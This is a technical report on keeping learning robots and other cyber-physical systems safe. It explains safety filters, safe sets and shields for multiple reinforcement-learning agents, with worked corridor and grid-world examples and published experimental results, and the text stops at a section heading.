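# Keeping Interacting Cyber-Physical Systems Safe While They Learn

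## What it means to be safe while learning, and what other agents change

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software senses and controls. Cars, drones, factory robots and power grids are examples. Engineers used to write nearly all of the control software by hand, starting from equations for the machine, but more and more of it now learns from data. A machine that learns can cope with conditions for which nobody wrote equations, but it spends some time controlling something heavy, fast or electrically live before it has learned to do so well. Safe learning is the study of how to prevent damage during that time, and most of its theory concerns one machine at a time. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a standard survey of the field, does not cover systems of several agents.

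Two delivery robots that share a hospital corridor can pass each other if each keeps to one side. Each robot has a controller that observes part of the system (its own position and speed, the distance to whatever is in front) and chooses the robot's actions (accelerate, brake, steer). Such a controller is called an agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, such as a point for each delivery and a small deduction for each second on the way. At the start it has no information about which actions earn rewards, so it must try some whose results it cannot predict. This is called exploration, and it is the source of the danger. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares methods and lists no intrinsic guarantee for reinforcement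 learning that works without a model of the machine, so any guarantee has to come from something that engineers add.

### When the learning happens

A learning phase is any period in which data still change the policy. The delivery robots have three such phases: in simulation before release, on the robots themselves, and between software versions once a fleet is operating.

A crash in simulation does no damage, but a policy trained there can still be dangerous on a real robot. The algorithm searches for whatever earns reward, and that can include exploiting an error in the simulator. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a policy that brakes late will score well in simulation but may hit a wall on the real floor. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that policies which exploit such errors can endanger the robot and the people near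 it.

A learned simulator can also fail to represent important failures, such as falls. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that replaces a physics simulator by predicting a four-legged robot's next state. Singh worked from a published recording of 200 seconds of walking with no falls. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still in a separate physics model. The missing falls may be the reason, but the recording was also very small. More accurate prediction did not ensure a working policy either. Eighteen retrained copies of the published simulator all predicted the test physics better than the original, but 13 of them still produced failing policies. Singh used no real robot, so the results only cover transfer from one simulation to another, which should be easier than transfer to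 a real robot.

Learning on hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the robot can crash while it learns. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms on which two different algorithms learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. One of the algorithms normally starts with 5,000 random actions. The team cut these to 2,000, which took about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during the experiments and took ten minutes to repair. The Open Ant is suited to learning this way because its motors are large for its size and its joints cannot drive one leg into another. A loaded delivery robot could not be allowed to drive at random among patients for four minutes. Yet simulation cannot fully replace learning on hardware. When the team moved a set of policies from simulation to the Open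 Ant, all of them walked, but the one that had been fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the hardware.

A working fleet's experience can train the next version of its software. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on one shared policy, updated it from what the robots did, and sent it back to them, reaching an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop with up to 96 robots, which raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. In these fleets, exploration means that a new version takes the robots into situations that the old version's data cover poorly, and many robots may get there on the same day. Both systems learn from a yes-or-no signal for task success that doesn't separately measure harm, so an update could raise the success rate while making the remaining failures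 more violent. It is also unclear whether an agent that never stops adapting will reliably retain its safety constraints after it has adapted to something new, according to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026).

### Failure, the safe set and the safety filter

Suppose one of the delivery robots is a metre from the wall at the end of the corridor and driving straight at it at 3 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second each second, and it has no room to turn. A robot with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. This robot needs 2.25 metres, so although it hasn't touched anything yet, it will crash whatever its policy does next.

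The crash is a failure state, meaning a state that the designers have declared unacceptable. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and it is smaller than the set of all non-failure states. One metre from the wall, the robot is inside the safe set at speeds up to 2 metres per second and outside it at any higher speed. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same point with a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Terms vary between papers, which can mislead. Hsu and colleagues use "maximal safe set" for what this report calls the safe set, while *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every non-failure state as safe and notes that some safe states lead inevitably to failure.

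"For ever" sounds impossible to check, but a one-step condition is enough. Write *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows when the system is in state *x* and the agent takes action *u*. Suppose a set Ω contains no failure state, and some policy π satisfies

$$f(x, \pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega.$$

Then one step from anywhere in Ω ends in Ω, so the next step does too, and the system can stay there indefinitely. It is easy to find a set with this property, but hard to find one large enough to work in. For example, all the positions in which the robot stands still and touches nothing form a set with this property, but a robot confined to them cannot make deliveries.

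A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes, passes it if the next state stays inside the safe set, and otherwise replaces it. Suppose the robot is 1.1 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second and choosing an action every tenth of a second. If it coasts, it will be 0.9 metres away and need 1 metre to stop, so the filter rejects coasting. If it brakes, it will be 0.91 metres away and need 0.81, so the filter passes braking. With a perfect filter, the learning algorithm can explore freely because no action it proposes can cause a failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives conditions under which the algorithm can still learn the best safe policy with the filter in place.

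Perfect filters are rare because the computation needed to find the whole safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard numerical method at six variables. One robot in the corridor has four (position along the corridor, position across it, heading and speed), so two robots have eight. Designers therefore use smaller safe sets that are easier to describe, for instance with barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of the set. Any such filter also depends on *f*. If a wet floor halves the braking rate and *f* doesn't account for it, the stopping distance doubles but the filter will still allow actions that drive the robot into the wall.

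### Never, seldom, or not much on average

Published methods offer safety guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is that failure never happens, but because no model is exact, in practice this guarantee holds only as long as every disturbance stays within a stated bound. For the delivery robot, the bound might be that the brakes always slow it by at least 1.5 metres per second every second. The filter then plans for the worst floor that the bound allows, so the robot drives more slowly than it needs to on every other floor.

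A weaker promise is that failure is improbable. Hsu and colleagues define this as a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, of never entering a failure state. Failures can then occur even when every assumption is true. The version in Brunke and colleagues applies to each time step separately, so failure can still become likely over many steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second, and is safe with probability 99.99% at each of them independently, has about a 3% chance of getting through an hour without a failure. Hsu and colleagues accept probabilistic promises for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubt them for cars, where the worst events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

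The weakest of the three requires only that the expected (average) total cost of unsafe events stay under a fixed amount, the cost budget. If the budget allows one bump per hundred deliveries, a policy that lightly bumps something once in every hundred deliveries meets it. So does a policy that makes 9,999 deliveries without a bump and then hits a hundred things on the next one.

When a safety guarantee applies matters as much as how strong it is. Some methods guarantee only that the finished policy is safe, and allow failures during learning. Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for the learning phase as well, to avoid costly hardware failures. All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about where and how the system operates, and Hsu and colleagues list the behaviour of nearby agents among those assumptions.

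### What the second robot changes

For a robot to get any work done around another agent, its designers must assume something about how that agent behaves. If they treated a second robot as just another disturbance, like a wet floor, the first would have to be ready for anything the second might do, including driving toward it at full speed. Very few states in a narrow corridor are safe against that, so the first robot would barely leave its charging station. An assumption about the other agent can fail in four ways that don't arise for a robot alone.

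Physical coupling is the most direct way one agent affects another. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models each agent's next state as a function of its own state, its action, a disturbance and a term for the other agents' influence. If the two robots carry a bed between them, one robot's braking slows the other, whatever action the other's policy has chosen.

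Agents that never touch can still need the same space. Garg and colleagues point out that each robot can check for itself whether it is clear of the walls, but the distance between two robots depends on both their states. Suppose two robots approach head-on at 1.5 metres per second each, with one metre between them and the same brakes as before. Each needs 0.56 metres to stop, so if each filter treats the other robot as a fixed obstacle, both calculate that one metre is enough. But the robots need 1.125 metres between them, and they collide. More cautious filters might instead stop the robots facing each other, each waiting for the other to clear the way. This deadlock breaks no safety rule, but it prevents the robots from making their deliveries.

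When several agents learn together, each agent's environment is non-stationary because the others change their policies. Suppose one robot has learned to keep right because a second robot always passed on the other side. If an update moves the second robot across, the first robot's unchanged policy puts the two on a collision course. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected reward can shift in this way while its own policy and the physical surroundings stay fixed, which invalidates the usual proofs that a single agent's learning will converge. If engineers computed the first robot's safe set from the second robot's previous behavior, the update also moves the boundary of that set, but the safety filter still uses the old boundary. This problem can arise even in a fleet run by one operator, because robots may run different versions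 of the policy during learning, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes of its own system.

Giving every robot the same version removes that mismatch but creates another problem, because identical policies fail in the same situations. Suppose a robot misjudges an oncoming robot once in every thousand encounters, and two robots collide only if both misjudge at once. If their errors are independent, they collide once in a million encounters. If they run the same policy and glare from a window confuses both at once, the rate can be as high as one in a thousand.

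## One robot learning behind a safety filter

A safety filter prevents crashes while a robot learns, but it also takes choices away from the learning algorithm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, October 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce a single robot's long-run performance, although many researchers had concluded that filtering must make the robot worse at its job. The proof is short and lists its assumptions, so it is easy to see which of them fails when a second robot starts learning nearby.

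### The perfect filter and the filtered environment

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process: a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, the probabilities *P* of each next state, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the discounted sum of its rewards. Oh and colleagues add a failure set *F* and require that the agent never enter it:

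$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t]=1.$$

They call this a safety-critical Markov decision process. It is what remains of a cost budget when the budget is exactly zero.

Let Ω\* be the whole safe set, not one of the smaller sets that practical filters use. An action is safe in state *s* if every state that might follow, however improbable, lies in Ω\*. Write *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) for the set of these actions. A perfect filter is a function φ that meets two conditions at every state in Ω\*:

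$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

A filter that brakes fully at every step could meet the first condition, but it would violate the second, which allows it to interfere only when necessary. Suppose the delivery robot is 1.1 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by up to 2 metres per second each second. If it brakes at half strength for the next tenth of a second, it will be 0.905 metres from the wall and need 0.9025 metres to stop. That is just enough room, so a perfect filter has to allow half-strength braking. It must replace coasting, and can do so with full braking or with the gentlest braking that is still safe.

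The filtered environment is the same world with the filter built in. When the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, the environment returns the next state and reward for φ(*s*, *a*). The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. It treats "coast" as an action that slows the robot down when a wall is near.

### The three claims

Learning in the filtered environment is safe with any algorithm, however bad its intermediate policies are, because every training episode starts in Ω\* and the filter allows only actions that keep the system there.

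The second claim is that an algorithm proved to converge on any ordinary decision process with bounded rewards and fixed probabilities also converges behind the filter, under the same side conditions. Because the filter is a fixed function, the filtered environment is a process of this kind, and the proof applies with the filtered probabilities and rewards in place of the originals. The side conditions must then hold in the filtered environment. For example, many such proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

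Optimality takes one more step. The best achievable return from a state, *V*(*s*), satisfies the Bellman equation, which in the filtered environment reads

$$V(s)=\sup_{a\in A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

By the first condition on the filter, φ(*s*, *a*) is always a safe action, and by the second, every safe action is φ(*s*, *a*) for some *a*. The right-hand side is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions in the unfiltered environment. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return that any safe policy can earn. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on after training. The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to learn such a policy.

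### A simulated car with two filters

Oh and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, using a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the square wall around them. In the Circle task, its reward increases with its speed along a circle, and it fails if it crosses the wall outside the circle.

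Nobody can compute a perfect filter for this car, whose sensors deliver 40 numbers at each step in Circle and 72 in Goal. The team first trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, along with a value function that estimates how safe each state is. The first of two filters overrides the car whenever this estimate is too low. The second, a rollout filter, simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a stop. Because a stopped car stays safe, a poor fallback makes the rollout filter stricter but not unsafe.

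The task policies behind both filters learned with the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which works with a cost budget. Over five runs of each task, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The value filter's estimates contain errors, so it allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline. Unfiltered SAC had the most violations in Circle, and CPO had the most in Goal.

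Filtering did not lower the returns. In Goal, both filtered policies did about as well as unfiltered SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the policy behind the rollout filter learned fastest and finished with clearly higher returns than the others, probably because Circle rewards driving fast near a wall. An unfiltered car keeps hitting the wall and starting again, while the filtered one spends that time driving.

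These results are weaker evidence about a physical robot than they may seem from the count of zero violations. The team counted violations over 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle, but left out the 2 million steps of simulation in which the safety policy behind the filters had already trained. The car was also simulated, so the rollout filter, which forecasts by simulation, never met conditions that its simulator lacked, such as a wet floor. Finally, the rollout filter is safe but not perfect, so the experiment shows only that it did not reduce performance relative to these baselines, while the theorem makes a stronger claim about the best safe policy.

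### When a filter does cost performance

There were good grounds for the earlier view. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that the result can be worse than the best safe policy. For example, a delivery robot may have learned to drive straight past a trolley at an unsafe full speed. The nearest safe action might be to creep straight ahead, even if swerving at almost full speed would also be safe and save more time, because the filter selects actions by distance and ignores reward. The paper traces the loss to learning methods that don't account for the replacement, and gives corrections for several of them. This is compatible with the theorem, because a robot that trains in the filtered environment finds out that proposing full speed leads to creeping, and can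 learn to propose the swerve instead.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared policies trained with and without a safety filter on a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that was slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use, so a policy that followed the path exactly would keep triggering the filter. The policies trained with the filter also started each episode from a safe state and received a penalty α‖*u* − *u*′‖² whenever the filter changed the proposed action *u* to *u*′. The highest possible return was 250.

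| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of the controls | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training reduced the first policy's return by about a tenth and made its flight jerky. Engineers call this chattering. The policy pushes against a limit, the filter pushes back, and this repeats at the next step. Hsu and colleagues point out that even a perfect filter can cause it. Training with the filter helped, but less than it appears to in the table, because an unfiltered policy that was suitably penalized for each violation reached 210.3. The α = 1 policy had also come to depend on the filter and flew badly without it. The remaining 0.22% of violations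 occurred because the team had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.

On the real drone, the filter needed a bound on its model's error. The largest error the team had measured was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they set the bound at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. This was a sensible choice for a light drone in a laboratory, but it meant that the worst case the filter allowed for was smaller than some errors the team had already measured.

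A filter can slow learning even when it is present from the start. If the delivery robot near the wall proposes to coast, to brake very gently or to accelerate, a nearest-action filter turns all three into the same half-strength braking, and all three earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Most modern algorithms improve a policy by small steps in whichever direction raises the estimated return, and no direction among these proposals raises it. After 50 such steps in a simulated quadrotor example, the policy still proposed an unsafe action, and the filter's replacement was still not the best safe action. The best policy exists, as the theorem requires, but the algorithm may not find it. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports the physical effects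 on a humanoid robot whose policy kept reaching for a place that the filter had blocked. The hand oscillated, and the jerks disturbed the rest of the body.

The usual remedy is to penalize the filter's corrections, as in the drone experiment. In principle the penalty doesn't lower the best safe policy's return, because that policy can propose safe actions directly and needs no correction. In practice the return depends on the penalty's weight α, and at α = 100 the drone's return fell to 202.4.

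Overcautious filters do more lasting harm. If a filter keeps the robot inside some smaller set Ω, the argument about the Bellman equation still holds with Ω in place of Ω\*, but the robot now converges to the best policy that never leaves Ω. For example, a filter that assumes the brakes are half as strong as they really are will limit the delivery robot to 1.4 metres per second at one metre from the wall, where 2 would be safe, and more training will not raise that limit. Poor perception can have the same effect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that work from a compressed description of a camera image. If the description merges a scene in which an action is safe with one in which it is dangerous, the filter must block the action in both. At one calibration setting, filters using a description designed for safety blocked about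 half as many safe actions as those using the two alternatives.

### A second robot at the doorway

The theorem rests on four standing assumptions. The safe set is not empty (with some technical conditions on the spaces involved), every episode starts inside it, a perfect and unchanging filter exists, and the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. A second robot that is learning breaks the last of these. If *b* is the second robot's action and π<sub>k</sub> its policy after its *k*-th update, the first robot faces the probabilities

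$$P_k(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_k(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

and these change with every *k*. The designers of the first robot's filter then have to choose which actions *b* it should allow for.

Suppose the first robot tows a trolley and cannot reverse. It waits in a bay where nothing can hit it, and has to reach a similar bay on the other side of a doorway one robot wide. The crossing takes 4 seconds. The second robot works on the far side and is never more than 3 seconds from the doorway. In all thousand encounters so far, it has stopped and let the first robot through.

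If the filter allows for everything the second robot could physically do, an action counts as safe only if the next state is safe for every *b*. This protects the first robot whatever the second one learns, because π<sub>k</sub> does not appear in the condition. But the second robot could always reach the doorway before the first had left it, and could still drive into the first robot if it stopped halfway. The filter therefore never lets the first robot leave its bay. The robot still earns as much as the best safe policy, so the optimality claim is true, but it is useless here because that policy makes no deliveries.

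Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it in dense crowds, where a planner that plans for the worst case finds no permissible way forward. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) uses a worst-case filter of this kind for several agents, and argues that it should restrict them noticeably only when they are close to danger. That is plausible in an open hall, but at the doorway the only route runs through the danger. If the second robot's rounds sometimes took it more than 4 seconds away, the first could cross then.

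Even when a worst-case filter still lets the robots do their work, the convergence claim no longer applies while both robots are learning. Suppose the hospital has two doorways, each wide enough that the robots cannot collide, but the robots slow each other down when they use the same one. If both used the left doorway last week, each learns that the right one is quicker. This week both use the right one and learn the opposite. They could keep switching indefinitely without ever being unsafe. If the second robot stopped learning and kept to a fixed policy, the first would again face fixed probabilities, and the theorem would apply from then on.

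Three of the theorem's authors later worked on *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which states that the single-agent guarantee "does not carry over directly" to competing robots. In place of the convergence claim, the paper proves a result about equilibria, pairs of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. If both players have perfect worst-case filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. The result leaves open whether two learning robots will ever reach an equilibrium, and it covers only contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

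In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a learned worst-case filter did not prevent every violation. Two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The robots that trained and played with the filter got through 90.0% of games without a violation and won 76.5%. Adding the same filter to other policies only after training made them safer but hardly improved their results, because the filter kept having to override their actions. Against a human opponent, a real robot with the full method avoided violations in 8 of 10 trials as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender.

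The designers of the doorway filter could instead rely on the second robot's record. A filter built on that robot's present policy treats the doorway as free, so the first robot can make its deliveries. But the second robot loses a little reward for every second it waits, and its learning algorithm eventually finds that going first earns more. The next time the first robot enters, the second sets off from 3 seconds away, and they meet in the doorway with a second of the crossing left. The filter approved every action because each was safe according to its map, which was based on the old policy. In the theorem's terms, an action *b* that used to have probability zero now has a positive one, so Ω\* has shrunk. If the second robot yielded in all of a thousand earlier encounters, that is fair evidence that its old policy failed to yield in less than about 0.3% of encounters, but it is no evidence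 about the new policy.

Between these extremes, a filter can narrow or widen the range of behaviour it allows for as it watches the other agent. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) also accounts for what the robot could still find out about the others. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters which adapt to observed behaviour usually can no longer guarantee safety for all time unless the designers assume more about the people or machines being watched, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that such filters often fail more. At the doorway, an assumption that stays true after updates would help more than a better forecast. If the second robot has its own filter that never lets it enter an occupied doorway, and no update can alter that filter, the first robot can cross safely no matter what the second has learned overnight, though its safety then depends on a component that somebody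 else has to maintain.

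## Agents in a grid world learning behind shields

A component that could stop either robot at the doorway would not need to predict what the second robot had learned overnight. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes such a component, and presents the first method to guarantee safety for several reinforcement learning agents while they learn. The component is a shield, a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a finite model of the system. Most of the tests took place in grid worlds, boards on which each agent moves one square at a time. These agents have no momentum or brakes that could fail, so the results are limited evidence about physical robots, but a small board makes each step of the method easy to follow.

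### Two agents on six squares

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain the method with six squares in a row, numbered 1 to 6 from the left. A blue agent stands on square 3 and an orange agent on square 4. At each step, both agents simultaneously choose to go left, go right or stay. Reaching square 1 or 6 earns 10 points, and colliding loses 1.

The designers first write down the safety rule. Let *d* be the number of blue's square minus the number of orange's, so *d* is now −1. The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

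$$\begin{aligned}\Box\neg\big[\,(d=0)\;&\vee\;\big(d=-1\wedge\{(\text{stay},\text{left})\vee(\text{right},\text{left})\vee(\text{right},\text{stay})\}\big)\\ &\vee\;\big(d=1\wedge\{(\text{stay},\text{right})\vee(\text{left},\text{right})\vee(\text{left},\text{stay})\}\big)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Blue's action comes first in each pair. The box means "always", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The agents must never share a square, and neighbours must never choose a pair of actions that makes them collide. The rule has to cover actions as well as positions because of pairs such as (right, left). From squares 3 and 4, this pair would swap the agents, and *d* would jump from −1 to 1 without being 0.

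The next step is to build a coarse model that records only how each of the nine pairs of actions changes *d*. It leaves out rewards and goals, so the agents still have to learn those. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that for a team of rescue robots, a low-resolution satellite image might be enough to build the shield, though not to plan the robots' routes.

The rule and the model together define a game between two players. One player is the environment, which announces the current *d*. The other player stands for both agents at once and answers with a pair of actions. The agents win if the game never reaches an unsafe state. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such games backwards. Start with the set *B*<sub>0</sub> of unsafe states, and keep adding the states from which the agents can no longer be sure of escaping:

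$$B_{k+1}=B_k\cup\{g:\text{ for every action of the agents, some reply leads from } g \text{ into } B_k\}.$$

When a round adds no new states, the states still outside the set form the winning region, which is the safe set of the finite model. The time needed to find this region grows linearly with the size of the game.

On the six squares the calculation ends at once, because two agents on different squares can both stay where they are. Every state except *d* = 0 is in the winning region. When the agents are neighbours, six of the nine pairs of actions are safe. When one empty square separates them, eight are safe, and the ninth would send both agents into that square. The calculation takes more rounds when agents have momentum. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) computed a shield for simulated particles that carry their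 speed from one step to the next. The shield had to exclude states in which the particles were still apart but could no longer avoid each other.

### Correcting an action

Suppose blue stays on square 3 and orange proposes to go left. The pair (stay, left) would leave the winning region, so the shield replaces it with (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of −1. Without the penalty, "left" and "stay" would have the same result when orange is beside blue. This is the action aliasing that slowed the filtered robots in the last section.

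The shield follows a principle of minimal interference. It leaves safe pairs alone and corrects unsafe ones by changing the actions of as few agents as possible. (Stay, stay) changes only orange's action, but (left, left) would also be safe and would change only blue's, moving it out of orange's way. Blue would then take the penalty for a conflict that orange's move had created. Both corrections satisfy the principle, so a software detail may determine which agent learns to give way.

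The shield does not prevent deadlock either. If blue were rewarded only at square 6 and orange only at square 1, the two agents could stand face to face on squares 3 and 4 forever. In the example, both agents are rewarded at either end, so they can learn to walk apart.

The shield's guarantee survives every policy update, as the worst-case filter's does at the doorway. It holds only if the model is correct, the shield receives both agents' proposed actions before either moves, and every agent that could cause a collision obeys the shield. The guarantee does not ensure that the agents learn anything useful. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could test whether they do only by experiment, because there is no general proof that agents learning together converge.

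### Making collisions expensive

Engineers usually discourage collisions by deducting points for them and raising the deduction until collisions become rare. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this approach on four maps (ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY) where two agents each had to reach their own target. An agent lost 1 point for an ordinary move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The collision penalty was 30 points in the main experiments, but the team varied it in this test.

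With independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment, none of the penalties tested reliably prevented collisions. Higher penalties also made the agents take longer to reach their targets, and on the MIT and SUNY maps some agents stopped trying to reach them, since an agent that stays still avoids the penalty. CQ-learning, in which an agent takes the other into account only where it has detected a conflict, did much better. Its collisions fell quickly even at low penalties, but not to zero.

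A penalty works only after the agent has collided often enough to learn from it. The agents also still chose random actions 5% of the time during evaluation. A penalty cannot prevent collisions caused by these actions, but a shield can because it checks every action, including random ones.

### Dividing the board among several shields

A single central shield soon becomes too large to compute as agents are added. With five actions each (four directions and staying), two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have almost 10 million. On a board of 100 squares, four agents have about 100 million possible arrangements and five have 10 billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle models with billions of states. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps with an ordinary desktop processor.

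Their solution was to use several smaller shields, called factored shields, each responsible for one area of the board and whichever agents are in it. On the six squares, one shield could cover squares 1 to 3 and another squares 4 to 6. Each shield has to handle only as many agents as its area may hold at once, so a larger board needs more shields but not bigger ones.

When an agent crosses the border between two shields, both must allow the move. For example, if orange tries to move from square 4 to square 3, it leaves the right-hand shield and joins the left-hand one. If blue is staying on square 3, the left-hand shield blocks the move. The right-hand shield still allows orange to leave, so a coordination step makes orange stay.

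Now a green agent on square 5 wants to move to square 4. If the right-hand shield let green move because orange was expected to leave, and orange stayed, the two would collide. Each shield is therefore designed to be safe even if the other blocks a crossing, and green must wait until orange has gone. These delays at borders are one reason why agents with factored shields sometimes earn less reward than agents with a central one. The method also requires that an agent can always stop at once and stay put, which a moving car cannot do.

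The table gives the average reward of CQ-learning on the four maps after 1,000 training episodes. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

| Map | Reward, no shield | Collisions, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.53 | 0.40 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 88.96 | 0.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 0.90 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 0.30 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

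The central shield raised the reward on three maps and hardly lowered it on the fourth. Factored shields lowered the reward by a few points on the Pentagon map and lost most of the central shield's advantage on the MIT map. Independent Q-learning without a shield had the best result on the MIT map, averaging 77.33 with no collisions, but it averaged 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map.

Factored shields made it possible to test four agents. In two navigation tasks, Cross and Antipodal, the agents had to reach assigned targets quickly. They learned with MADDPG, an algorithm based on neural networks. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in Cross and 14,419 in Antipodal, or roughly seven for every ten episodes in Antipodal. The shielded agents had none in either task. Rewards were similar in Cross, but the unshielded agents earned more in Antipodal. The penalty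 for a collision was only 1 point, so they may have gained more reward by driving through one another than by avoiding collisions.

The zeros follow from the way the team built the shields, so they confirm only that the software works as designed on a board that matches its model. The rewards are more informative, and they suggest that shielding usually reduces them only slightly when agents rarely need the same square.

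### Shields that do not communicate

A central shield must receive every agent's proposal before anyone moves, and factored shields must exchange messages at their borders. Neither approach works for robots with poor radio contact. Melcer and colleagues therefore split a central shield into one shield per agent, such that every combination of permitted actions is safe. Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions one at a time, keeping each only if all the combinations it creates are safe.

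Suppose blue is on square 2, orange is on square 4, and the algorithm starts from (stay, stay). It can allow blue to go left or right, since orange is staying. It can then allow orange to go right, but not left, because blue might enter square 3 at the same time. Blue has the right of way to square 3 only because the algorithm considered it first. When the agents are neighbours, the same procedure stops them from moving together in the same direction. For example, (left, left) is safe, but orange may not go left because blue might stay.

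In the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. These averages include the many states in which the agents are far apart, so they understate how much the shields restrict agents that are close together. There were no collisions, and rewards under the separate shields were mostly close to those under the central shield.

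In one of the particle tasks, where the agents could observe each other's positions but not their speeds, agents with separate shields earned more than those with a central shield (82.8 against 70.9), possibly because a central shield may allow an agent's action at one moment and block it the next, depending on what the other agent proposed. The environment then seems non-stationary to a learner that cannot observe the proposal, whereas a local shield always responds to the same observations in the same way.

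Some tasks have no useful local shield if each agent's actions must be safe whatever the others do. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found none for the chosen safety rules in three of their six test environments. In one, a runner passes through doors that stay open only while teammates stand on pressure plates, and the runner must always have a way back. The teammates might step off at any time, so a cautious shield must keep the runner out of the doorways. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by letting each shield rely on proven guarantees from the other shields. Their method extends the assume-guarantee shields in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024).

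### Agents that see only part of the board

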